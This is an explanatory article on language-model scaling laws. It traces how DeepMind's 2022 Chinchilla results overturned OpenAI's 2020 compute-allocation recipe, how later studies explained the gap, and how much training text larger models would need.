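# The 2022 Chinchilla results and the argument that text, not compute, would limit language models

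## How language models were scaled before 2022

In March 2022 the AI company DeepMind reported that the largest language models of the day had been trained on far too little text for their size. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers who double a model's size should also double its training text. To test this, they built Chinchilla, a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, and trained it on more than four times as much text with the same amount of computing. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

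The Chinchilla result implied that if every larger model needed proportionally more text, developers might run out of publicly available writing while they still had money to buy more chips. Before 2022, they had mostly planned as though text were plentiful. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), had given them a reason to do so in its method for allocating a training budget.

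### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are often whole words and often parts of words. Before training, software splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each one with a number. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Gopher, used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A corpus has more tokens than words. The web pages on which Kaplan and colleagues trained their models had about 1.4 tokens per word. The letter D stands for the number of tokens used in training.

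Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and training consists of changing them little by little so that the predictions improve. Their count, N, is the model's size. (Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens, because the trends came out cleaner without them.)

Loss measures how bad a language model's predictions are. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over many tokens. A loss of 3 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 5 per cent, and a loss of 2 to about 14 per cent. The average loss cannot reach zero, because the earlier text does not always determine the next token.

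Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The approximation leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text the model processes at once, but this is small for models of the usual shape. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³, operations. This is roughly 3,600 petaflop/s-days, the unit OpenAI usually uses in its papers (10¹⁵ operations a second for a day).

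The formula fixes only the product of N and D, so the same amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on much more. *ÜberWeb* (2026), which still uses the approximation, estimates that Qwen3-1.7B took 3.7 × 10²³ operations to train, slightly more than GPT-3. The Qwen model has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many. OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 both set out to determine how to choose between such extremes.

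### The OpenAI recipe of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion. The text was WebText2, a collection of web pages to which Reddit users had linked in posts that earned at least three points, and the researchers cut it into subsets of between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that loss followed three power laws, meaning that each doubling of an input lowered the loss by a constant percentage:

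- with size as the only limit, L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076, so doubling the model lowers the loss by about 5 per cent;
- with text as the only limit, L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095, so doubling the text lowers it by about 6 per cent;
- with compute as the only limit, and well spent, L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050, so doubling the compute lowers it by about 3 per cent.

N₀, D₀ and C₀ are fitted constants. Each law holds only "when not bottlenecked by the other two" inputs, as the paper puts it, and the later debate about text depends on this condition. Suppose a cook makes cheese sandwiches, each from two slices of bread and one slice of cheese. With 20 slices of bread and 30 of cheese, the cook can make ten. Ten more slices of cheese would change nothing, but two more slices of bread would make an eleventh sandwich. Bread is the binding constraint, meaning the input that would improve the result if the cook had more of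 it alone. If the cook had 80 slices of bread and still 30 of cheese, cheese would be the binding constraint.

Model size and text behave less abruptly than bread and cheese. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a joint formula,

L(N, D) = [(N₀/N)^0.74 + D₀/D]^0.103

with N₀ about 6.4 × 10¹³ and D₀ about 1.8 × 10¹³ in this fit. Hold the text at 22 billion tokens, roughly all of WebText2, and let the model grow. The formula gives a loss of 2.37 for a model of one billion parameters, 2.12 for ten billion and 2.02 for a hundred billion. An infinitely large model would reach only 2.00. The first tenfold increase in size is well worth having. After the second, almost everything that remains depends on D, and text has become the binding constraint.

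A developer with enough text to avoid this still had to decide how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training. The separate laws seem to favour text, since doubling it lowers the loss slightly more than doubling the model does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out this oddity. Kaplan and colleagues based their recipe instead on how loss falls during a training run. They described the loss as the sum of two terms, one that shrinks with model size (exponent 0.077) and one that shrinks with the number of training steps (exponent 0.76). Doubling the steps cuts the second term by about 40 per cent, so it soon becomes small and longer training makes little difference. Only a bigger model reduces the first term, which is then the larger of the two. Minimising the sum for a fixed budget led them to an unusual rule, which was to stop training while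 the loss is still about 10 per cent above the level the model would eventually reach, and to use the compute saved for a larger model.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. The exponents add up to one, as they must if compute is proportional to model size times the number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later quoted the result as saying that ten times the compute calls for a model about 5.5 times larger and only about 1.8 times as much text. By the original exponents, a millionfold increase in compute would call for a model some 24,000 times larger and about 42 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of this imbalance to a learning-rate schedule that Kaplan and colleagues had not matched to the length of each run.

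Kaplan and colleagues described data requirements as "growing very slowly" with compute, and wrote in their discussion, "Big models may be more important than big data." The amount of data required also looked manageable. At GPT-3's level of compute, the formula in the body of their paper gives a requirement of roughly 300 billion tokens, and the coefficient in the appendix, which is half as large, gives between 150 and 200 billion.

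Much more text was available than models were being trained on. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, described Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as containing nearly a trillion words, enough to train the largest model without repeating any passage. After OpenAI filtered its copy for quality, 410 billion tokens remained, and GPT-3 was trained on fewer than half of them. OpenAI chose to repeat good text, with about three passes over Wikipedia and over WebText2, rather than use more of the ordinary web. It accepted that this would cause "a small amount of overfitting", in which a model learns the particulars of its training text rather than general patterns.

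### A conflict between the laws

Kaplan and colleagues noticed a contradiction in their recipe and described it in the same paper. Their compute law predicts that ten times the compute, used well, lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. Their data law gives the lowest loss that any model can reach with a given amount of text. Because the recipe adds little text as compute grows, the same tenfold increase lowers that minimum by only 6 or 7 per cent. With enough compute, the predicted loss would fall below the minimum, and at that point the two laws cannot both be right.

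Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days of compute, 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens of data, and warned that each figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. They expected their laws to break down at or before that point, and conjectured that it might be where a model has extracted all the reliable information in text. In January 2020 they described the crossing as "still many orders of magnitude away in both compute and model size".

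GPT-3 appeared four months later and used more than a third of the compute at the estimated crossing, with about a sixth of the parameters. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten, so GPT-3 may already have passed the crossing. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that text should grow about fivefold for each eightfold increase in model size to keep overfitting negligible when a model is trained until it stops improving. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, their formula gives about a trillion tokens, more than three times what it was trained on. They added that training that far is usually a poor use of compute, so the rule was not advice on how much text to use.

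In October 2020, OpenAI researchers returned to the problem in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They reported that the best model size grew as roughly C^0.7 for images, video and mathematics as well as for language, which made favoring larger models look like a general rule for Transformers. They also reproduced the contradiction with small images. To explain it, they proposed, as an untested hypothesis, that because larger models learn more from each example, a large enough model would learn nearly everything on its first pass through the data. Its progress would then follow the data law, and a second pass would add nothing. If so, they wrote, the balance between model size and dataset size "may eventually change".

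The blogger nostalgebraist explained the consequence in *The scaling inconsistency*, a post about the October paper, by comparing training to quarrying. The dataset is the quarry, and a larger model is a better machine for extracting stone. While the machine is poor, improving it is the easiest way to get more stone. But no machine can extract more than the quarry holds, and once the quarry is exhausted, getting more stone requires a bigger one. In OpenAI's own graph, the learning curve of the full GPT-3 already lay close to the data law. From this, nostalgebraist inferred that dataset size would soon become the "active constraint" on performance, and that scaling on text alone would not remain productive much past GPT-3.

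The inference about the balance between model size and text followed fairly directly from OpenAI's curves, but the claim about the supply of text was weaker. The post treated the 410 billion tokens in the GPT-3 paper as the whole of Common Crawl, but they were only what remained of one selection after heavy filtering. In the comments, one person doubted that anyone could build a text collection ten times larger and equally varied. Another replied that sources such as the code-sharing site GitHub contain far more than code and would work well. By the end of 2021, DeepMind had assembled MassiveText, a corpus whose parts add up to about 2.35 trillion tokens, nearly six times the 410 billion. Both commenters could have found some support in this corpus, which was mostly books, news and code.

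Well before Chinchilla, people who followed the research closely had discussed a limit set by the supply of text. OpenAI's papers described this limit as a problem to solve later, while the blog post described it as near. Neither the papers nor the blog post had much visible effect on what developers built.

### Three hundred billion tokens

GPT-3's performance supported the case for building larger models. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, reported that many observers were surprised that so large an increase in size had not brought diminishing returns. Other developers followed with bigger models, and most kept GPT-3's design and token count. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, described its Jurassic-1 models as inspired by GPT-3 in *Jurassic-1 Technical Details and Evaluation*, and VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival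 OpenAI's GPT-3* reported a training set of 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and NVIDIA then presented what they called the largest model of its kind in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022). The sizes and token counts below come from Hoffmann and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND) |
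|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |

MT-NLG favored parameters over text even more than Kaplan and colleagues had advised. It used about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. For that increase, their exponents implied a model of about 365 billion parameters trained on about 390 billion tokens. Microsoft and NVIDIA instead tripled the parameters and used slightly less text than GPT-3 had. Plans for still larger models rested on similar assumptions. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) estimated the training time for a trillion-parameter model and assumed that 450 billion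 tokens would be enough.

Lack of text does not explain the convention. Gopher's 300 billion training tokens were 12.8 per cent of MassiveText, so DeepMind could have trained on several times more without repeating anything. Doing so would have required more compute or a smaller model. Compute was the binding constraint, and developers chose to use almost all of any increase in it to add parameters.

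The convention also made it hard to see how much models were losing by not training on more text. For the Gopher paper, Rae and colleagues trained six models, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, each on the same 300 billion tokens, so comparing them could show the benefit of a larger model but not of more text.

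## The Chinchilla experiments and their token requirements, March 2022

A developer usually knows the compute budget for a large model before training starts, because it depends on how many chips are available and for how long. Few developers can afford to train such a model twice. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore asked how to divide a fixed compute budget, C, between model size, N, and the amount of training text, D, to get the lowest loss.

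Very small and very large models both waste compute. A very small model almost stops improving long before the budget runs out, and a very large one uses up the budget after processing little text. The compute-optimal combination of model size and number of training tokens lies in between, and the practical question was how it changes as budgets grow.

The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to just over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. Most of these models had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of those Kaplan and colleagues trained in 2020 had fewer than 100 million. The team trained each model size for several different lengths of time and adjusted the learning rate to suit each length.

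The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers commonly raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually along a cosine curve, whose length they must choose before training starts. Hoffmann and colleagues tried curves from 1 to 5 times as long as the run itself. When the curve was more than 25 per cent longer than the run, the final loss was clearly worse, because training ended while the learning rate was still high. A model measured halfway through a long schedule therefore performs worse than it would if the schedule had ended there, and anyone who uses such measurements to judge short training runs will underrate them.

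### Three ways to find the best split

The paper uses three methods, labeled Approaches 1 to 3. They process training runs differently but share many of the same runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experiments would be.

Approach 1 uses whole training curves. For each model size up to about 10 billion parameters, the team did four training runs, the longest using 16 times as many tokens as the shortest. Each run gives a curve of loss against compute used. The curves of small models fall early and then flatten, and the curves of larger models later cross below them. The lower edge of all the curves shows the lowest loss that any run reached for a given amount of compute. The team recorded the model size and token count of the best run at 1,500 compute values along this edge and fitted power laws to the results. Both the best model size and the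 best number of tokens grew as C^0.50, where C is compute. All of these points lay in the last 15 per cent of their runs, which is further evidence that the learning-rate schedule should end when training does.

Approach 2 uses only final losses. The team trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The smallest budget, for example, can train a model of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens or a model of one billion parameters on one billion tokens. For each budget, the team plotted loss against the logarithm of model size, fitted a parabola, and took its lowest point as the best size. They then fitted a power law through the nine best sizes. Model size grew as C^0.49 and tokens as C^0.51. Growth was also nearly equal on two datasets other than MassiveText, each tested with four budgets. The exponents for model size were 0.50 on C4,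 a public collection of web pages, and 0.53 on computer code from GitHub.

Many developers have since adopted Approach 2, including Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined its main approximation, that each valley is a parabola. They generated noise-free losses from DeepMind's published formula and applied the method to them. When they centred the tested sizes on the true optimum, the method recovered the exponents exactly but underestimated the tokens needed at 10²⁴ FLOP by 0.3 to 5.1 per cent, depending on how wide a range of sizes they tested. In real experiments, nobody knows the optimum in advance. If the tested sizes are off-centre by an amount that changes with the budget, the exponents are wrong too, and the published Chinchilla valleys show signs of this. Using data from the Chinchilla experiments, Czech and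 colleagues calculated that extrapolating the parabola fits to a budget of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP would waste 37.9 per cent of the compute, compared with the split from a direct fit. After they filtered the data for quality, the figure was 12.5 per cent. Approach 2 therefore supports roughly equal growth of model size and training tokens, but its exponents are not reliable to two decimal places.

Approach 3, the parametric fit, describes all the final losses with one formula:

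L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens for a limited number of steps. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the model-size term by about 21 per cent and doubling the tokens cuts the data term by about 18 per cent, but nothing reduces E. The joint formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020 has no equivalent of E, so its predicted loss falls towards zero as models and datasets grow.

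The sum is a convenient description rather than a derived law. Hoffmann and colleagues justified its three parts with statistical theory, which suggests exponents of about one half in simple cases, and then estimated the actual exponents from the data. Other formulas can fit as well or better. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a modified one on a later set of training runs. Both accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in loss, but the modified formula's error was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's when predicting the loss of models larger than those used in the fit.

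The best split follows from the formula by ordinary calculus. Replace D with C/(6N), so that only N can vary:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the middle term shrinks and the last one rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, which means where the derivative with respect to N is zero. This gives the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side measures how much a 1 per cent increase in model size would lower the loss, and the right side does the same for a 1 per cent increase in tokens. Both increases cost the same compute. If one of them helped more, the developer could lower the loss by moving compute to it, so at the optimum they must help equally. Combining the condition with N × D = C/6 gives the solution:

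- N = G × (C/6)^a, with a = β/(α + β)
- D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b, with b = α/(α + β)
- G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

The optimal number of parameters grows with compute as C^a, where a = β/(α + β), and the optimal number of tokens grows as C^b, where b = α/(α + β). Because β is smaller than α, the data term shrinks more slowly as its input grows, so tokens must grow faster than parameters to keep the two terms in balance. The paper gives a = 0.46 and b = 0.54.

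For Gopher's training budget, which DeepMind put at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the parametric fit gives an optimum of about 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. Increasing either by 1 per cent would lower the predicted loss by about 0.00035. These figures use the more precise exponents 0.3392 and 0.2849; with the rounded ones, the best model has only 32 billion parameters. The parametric fit contained errors, and Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that a corrected version agrees with Approaches 1 and 2.

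| Method | Model size grows as | Tokens grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Approach 1, training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Approach 2, fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Approach 3, parametric fit | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

With exponents of one half, the best use of a hundred times the compute is to train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. With the 2020 exponents, it is to train a model 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text. The results of the three DeepMind methods are much closer to one another than to the earlier result.

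### The test against Gopher

The three methods gave a best model size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, whereas Gopher had 280 billion. DeepMind tested this prediction by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Gopher. Chinchilla has the same number of layers as Gopher, but each is half as wide. The two training runs used about the same compute, though the approximation 6ND gives Chinchilla about a sixth more.

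DeepMind then ran both models on a long list of tests. The most important were MMLU, which has exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection written by many researchers.

| Test | What it measures | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench | average over 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h | reading comprehension, high-school level | 82.3% | 71.6% |
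| Natural Questions | factual questions, after 64 examples | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| LAMBADA | the last word of a passage | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| HellaSwag | everyday common sense | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| PIQA | physical common sense | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla's MMLU score was also higher than the 63.4 per cent that competitive forecasters had predicted for the best model in June 2023, over a year later. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four, including college mathematics, econometrics and formal logic. The largest gains were in reading and factual knowledge, while gains on common-sense tests were small or absent. Chinchilla also did better than MT-NLG on most of the tests for which both had results, although MT-NLG has 530 billion parameters, more than seven times as many as Chinchilla, and took about one and a half times as much compute to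 train.

Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla could look better than it is if its training text included passages from the tests. Such leakage was more likely for Chinchilla than for Gopher because it trained on more than four times as much text, including web pages and books that may contain those passages. The concern was greatest for tests that measure how well a model predicts existing documents. Chinchilla beat Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of such documents, but the team gave more weight to MMLU and BIG-bench because they considered leakage less of a concern there.

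Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than size and token count. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a newer optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes), stored a more precise copy of the parameters during training, slightly altered the vocabulary and drew somewhat more on books. In DeepMind's trials on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the new optimiser lowered the loss with size and text unchanged. Some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher therefore probably came from better training settings, though the paper does not estimate how much.

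A smaller experiment in the appendix avoids this problem. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the optimal model size is 4.68 billion parameters under Kaplan and colleagues' formula and 2.86 billion under Approach 1. The team trained one model close to each size, with the same batch size, maximum learning rate and proportions. The budget allowed about 60 billion tokens for the smaller model and about 35 billion for the larger one. The smaller model reached a lower final loss, which directly supports the new split, although at less than a five-hundredth of Gopher's budget.

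Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so it also needs about a quarter of the memory to run and about a quarter of the computation for each token it processes. This gave developers a reason to prefer smaller models trained on more text even where the gain in accuracy was modest.

### Why the 2020 result was different

Both teams trained Transformers on English text and fitted power laws to the losses, but got very different exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues offered two explanations. Kaplan and colleagues had used a learning-rate schedule designed for about 130 billion tokens and treated losses measured partway through training as the results of shorter runs, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. They had also worked mostly with small models, and the best model size follows a slightly different power law at small scale than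 at large scale.

The exponent describes how the need for tokens changes between small and large compute budgets. If a flaw in an experiment exaggerates that need for small models but not for large ones, the need will appear to grow more slowly with compute than it does. The unmatched schedule could have had this effect, because the best runs at small budgets are short. But Porian, Wortsman and colleagues pointed out in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) that DeepMind had shown only that an unmatched schedule raises the loss, not that it changes the exponent. Two groups tested the schedule's effect on the exponent in 2024.

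Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, looked first at how the two teams had counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens, and DeepMind included them. In a large model they hardly matter. In a small one they can outnumber all the others. From the sizes of DeepMind's models, Pearce and Song estimated the relation

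total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings. At N = 10 million, embeddings make up half of the model. If N grows tenfold from one million to ten million, the total grows only 3.5-fold, from about 5.7 million to about 20 million. Measured without embeddings, the best model size therefore seems to grow much faster at this scale than it does when every parameter counts.

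To see how much of the disagreement this could explain, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training runs for models of the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had trained, from under a thousand parameters to about 1.5 billion. They then fitted a power law to the results, leaving out the embedding parameters, and got an exponent of 0.74 with DeepMind's published constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. Both are close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020. The same loss curves can therefore produce either the Kaplan or the Chinchilla result, depending on whether embedding parameters are counted and on the range of model sizes.

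They checked this with five small real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without. Matching the learning-rate schedule to several training lengths, as DeepMind had done, gave 0.49, compared with 0.46 when each model had a single schedule. The effect was small and in the opposite direction from the one DeepMind had suggested.

Porian and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, close to that of the original OpenAI study. They reproduced that study's set-up and then removed its peculiarities one at a time, in more than 900 training runs on models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. After each change, they used two collections of web text to measure again how the best model size grows with compute.

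| Set-up, each line adding a change | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| As in the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Compute of the output layer included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warm-up fitted to model size | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay fitted to run length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size and optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting values are higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.88 and then calculated the lower figure to correct for batches that were too large for small models. When Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size but kept the rest of the 2020 set-up, they got 0.72, so their reproduction also matches the corrected figure.

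The first change is to count the computation in the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues had left this out, and so underestimated the computation needed for training by about 10 per cent for the larger models and about 90 per cent for the smallest.

The second change was to the length of the warm-up, which in the 2020 study was about 1.6 billion tokens for every size of model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of 10 million parameters should train on only 200 million tokens, so its best run would have ended long before the warm-up did. Small models had to train for longer than was efficient to get past it. A fault like this makes the need for tokens seem to grow slowly as models get larger. Porian and colleagues corrected it by making the warm-up as many tokens long as the model has parameters.

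Fitting the learning-rate decay to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, although DeepMind had given this as its explanation. In the last line of the table, the learning rate stays constant after the warm-up and the exponent is still near one half. Decay lowers the loss, and by more as compute grows, but it barely changes the best split between model size and data. The final correction was to tune the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting for each model size. Kaplan and colleagues had used half a million tokens per step, so the best runs for small models lasted only a few hundred steps.

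The two 2024 studies disagree about how much each cause contributed. Pearce and Song call the missing parameters the main cause. In the larger study, the missing computation accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the difference between the starting and final exponents, and the warm-up and tuning account for most of the rest. The studies disagree partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the corrected figure of 0.73 rather than the measured figure of 0.88. The larger study should carry more weight here because it used about a thousand times as much compute and varied more of the conditions. Its main weakness is that the team tuned the optimiser for models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, which might have favoured that ratio. They checked this and concluded that the effect was probably small.

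All the faults found in both studies mainly affect small models and fade as models grow. The slow growth in tokens that Kaplan and colleagues reported was therefore largely a result of measuring at small scale, and it was a poor guide for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. By 2024, researchers outside DeepMind had recovered an exponent near one half from OpenAI's own starting point.

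### Twenty tokens per parameter

If model size and training tokens grow at the same rate, the ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every compute budget. DeepMind's table of requirements, based on Approach 1, gives 20 to 22 tokens per parameter in every row, and Chinchilla was trained on exactly 20. People who used the paper soon reduced its results to 20 tokens per parameter, which *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives as the rule of thumb for compute-optimal training.

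At 20 tokens per parameter (D = 20N), the formula C = 6ND becomes C = 120N², so the best model size is the square root of C/120. For Gopher's 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, this gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla's size and training data. For the 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, it gives 51 billion parameters and one trillion tokens. GPT-3 was more than three times that size and was trained on less than a third as much text.

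The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the finding that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. In the final experiment of Porian and colleagues, the best ratio was between 14 and 16 on RefinedWeb and between 11 and 22 on OpenWebText2. They also report that the developers of the MiniCPM models found higher ratios than DeepMind had. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, DeepSeek's researchers found that size and tokens should grow roughly in proportion, but that a lower ratio is best for higher-quality text.

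Such differences arise partly because the ratio depends strongly on the constants in the loss formula. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) assumes that both exponents in the formula are one third. To find the best ratio, one then divides the data coefficient by the model-size coefficient and cubes the result. A dataset that doubled the data coefficient and left the other unchanged would raise the best ratio eightfold, from 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. Model size and the amount of text would still grow together.

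The tokeniser also matters, because one that packs more characters into each token turns the same text into fewer tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) measured text in bytes and found that the best number of bytes per parameter stayed constant in most of the set-ups it tested. On that evidence, the figure of 20 tokens per parameter depends partly on DeepMind's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and a model with longer tokens would need fewer of them.

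The Chinchilla rule minimises loss for a given amount of training compute, but it does not count the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use often choose a smaller model and train it on more tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

### How much text larger models would need

DeepMind's table lists how much compute and text a model of a given size needs to be compute-optimal. The paper's main text gives the estimates from Approach 1, and an appendix gives those from the other two approaches. The compute figures below come from Approach 1.

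| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to Gopher | Tokens, Approach 1 | Tokens, Approach 2 | Tokens, Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1/4,761 | 20.2 billion | 20.0 billion | 27.1 billion |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 1/46 | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion |
| 67 billion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1 | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 | 3.7 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 12.0 trillion |
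| 280 billion | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 17 | 5.9 trillion | 7.1 trillion | 20.1 trillion |
| 520 billion | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 60 | 11.0 trillion | 13.4 trillion | 43.5 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 221 | 21.2 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 22,516 | 216 trillion | 292 trillion | 1,426 trillion |

(The running text of the paper gives 4.2 trillion tokens for 175 billion parameters and 6.8 trillion for 280 billion, which is closer to Approach 2.)

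A compute-optimal model of GPT-3's size would already have needed about one and a half times the 2.35 trillion tokens in MassiveText. A model with a trillion parameters would have needed nine times the corpus, and one with ten trillion parameters more than 90 times.

The paper describes the estimates from the three methods as similar, but the parametric fit differs widely from the other two at large sizes. For a trillion parameters, it gives more than four times as many tokens as Approach 1, partly because its trillion-parameter model also uses more than four times as much compute. At equal compute, 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the parametric fit gives about 470 billion parameters and about 45 trillion tokens, roughly twice the 21.2 trillion of Approach 1. A difference of 0.04 in the exponent has little effect within the range of the experiments but a large effect far beyond it. The largest run in Approach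 2 used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the trillion-parameter model in Approach 1 would need more than 40,000 times as much.

Even the lowest of these estimates called for far more text than the 2020 exponent did. Suppose a developer in early 2022 had started from Gopher, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, and planned a run with 221 times the compute. Under the 2020 exponent, the number of tokens grows by a factor of 221^0.27, or about 4.3, so the run would need about 1.3 trillion tokens. DeepMind could have supplied them from MassiveText and had a trillion left over. The Chinchilla table gives 21.2 trillion for the same compute, about 16 times as many.

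That factor of 16 combines two changes. At Gopher's compute budget, DeepMind estimated that a model needed about five times as many tokens as Gopher had used. From there, the requirement grows by a factor of about 15 instead of 4.3, which adds a further factor of roughly 3.5. The first change was a one-off correction that a developer could make with text already available, as Chinchilla showed. The second would recur with every increase in compute, with each tenfold increase requiring about 3.2 times as much text for as long as the power law holds.

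These are the token requirements for the best use of compute, and a developer who falls short of them can still train a better model than Chinchilla. A trillion-parameter model trained on ten trillion tokens would have a higher loss than the same compute could achieve with enough text, but a lower loss than Chinchilla. The table also ties each token requirement to a compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that a trillion parameters was unlikely to be the best choice for anyone with less than about 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer would need 21 trillion tokens only once it had that much compute.

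### Datasets, and the limits of the experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that the projected amount of training data was "far beyond what is currently used to train large models", and that collecting datasets therefore mattered alongside engineering. They speculated that larger datasets would help only if the text was of high quality. They also warned that collecting trillions of tokens from the web would bring in more private information and toxic language and make it harder to keep test questions out of the training text. They did not estimate how much suitable text existed.

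"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" lists several limits to its results. Training at full scale is so expensive that DeepMind had only two comparable large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, and none at intermediate sizes. Two runs can show that one split of compute between parameters and tokens is better than another, but not which split gives the lowest loss. DeepMind did not train, for example, a 50-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens, which might have matched or beaten Chinchilla.

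*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* assumes that the best model size follows a power law at every compute budget, but its data show the best size growing slightly more slowly than the fitted line at high compute. The paper concludes that it might still overestimate the best size for large budgets. If so, its token estimates are too low, since a smaller model leaves compute for more tokens.

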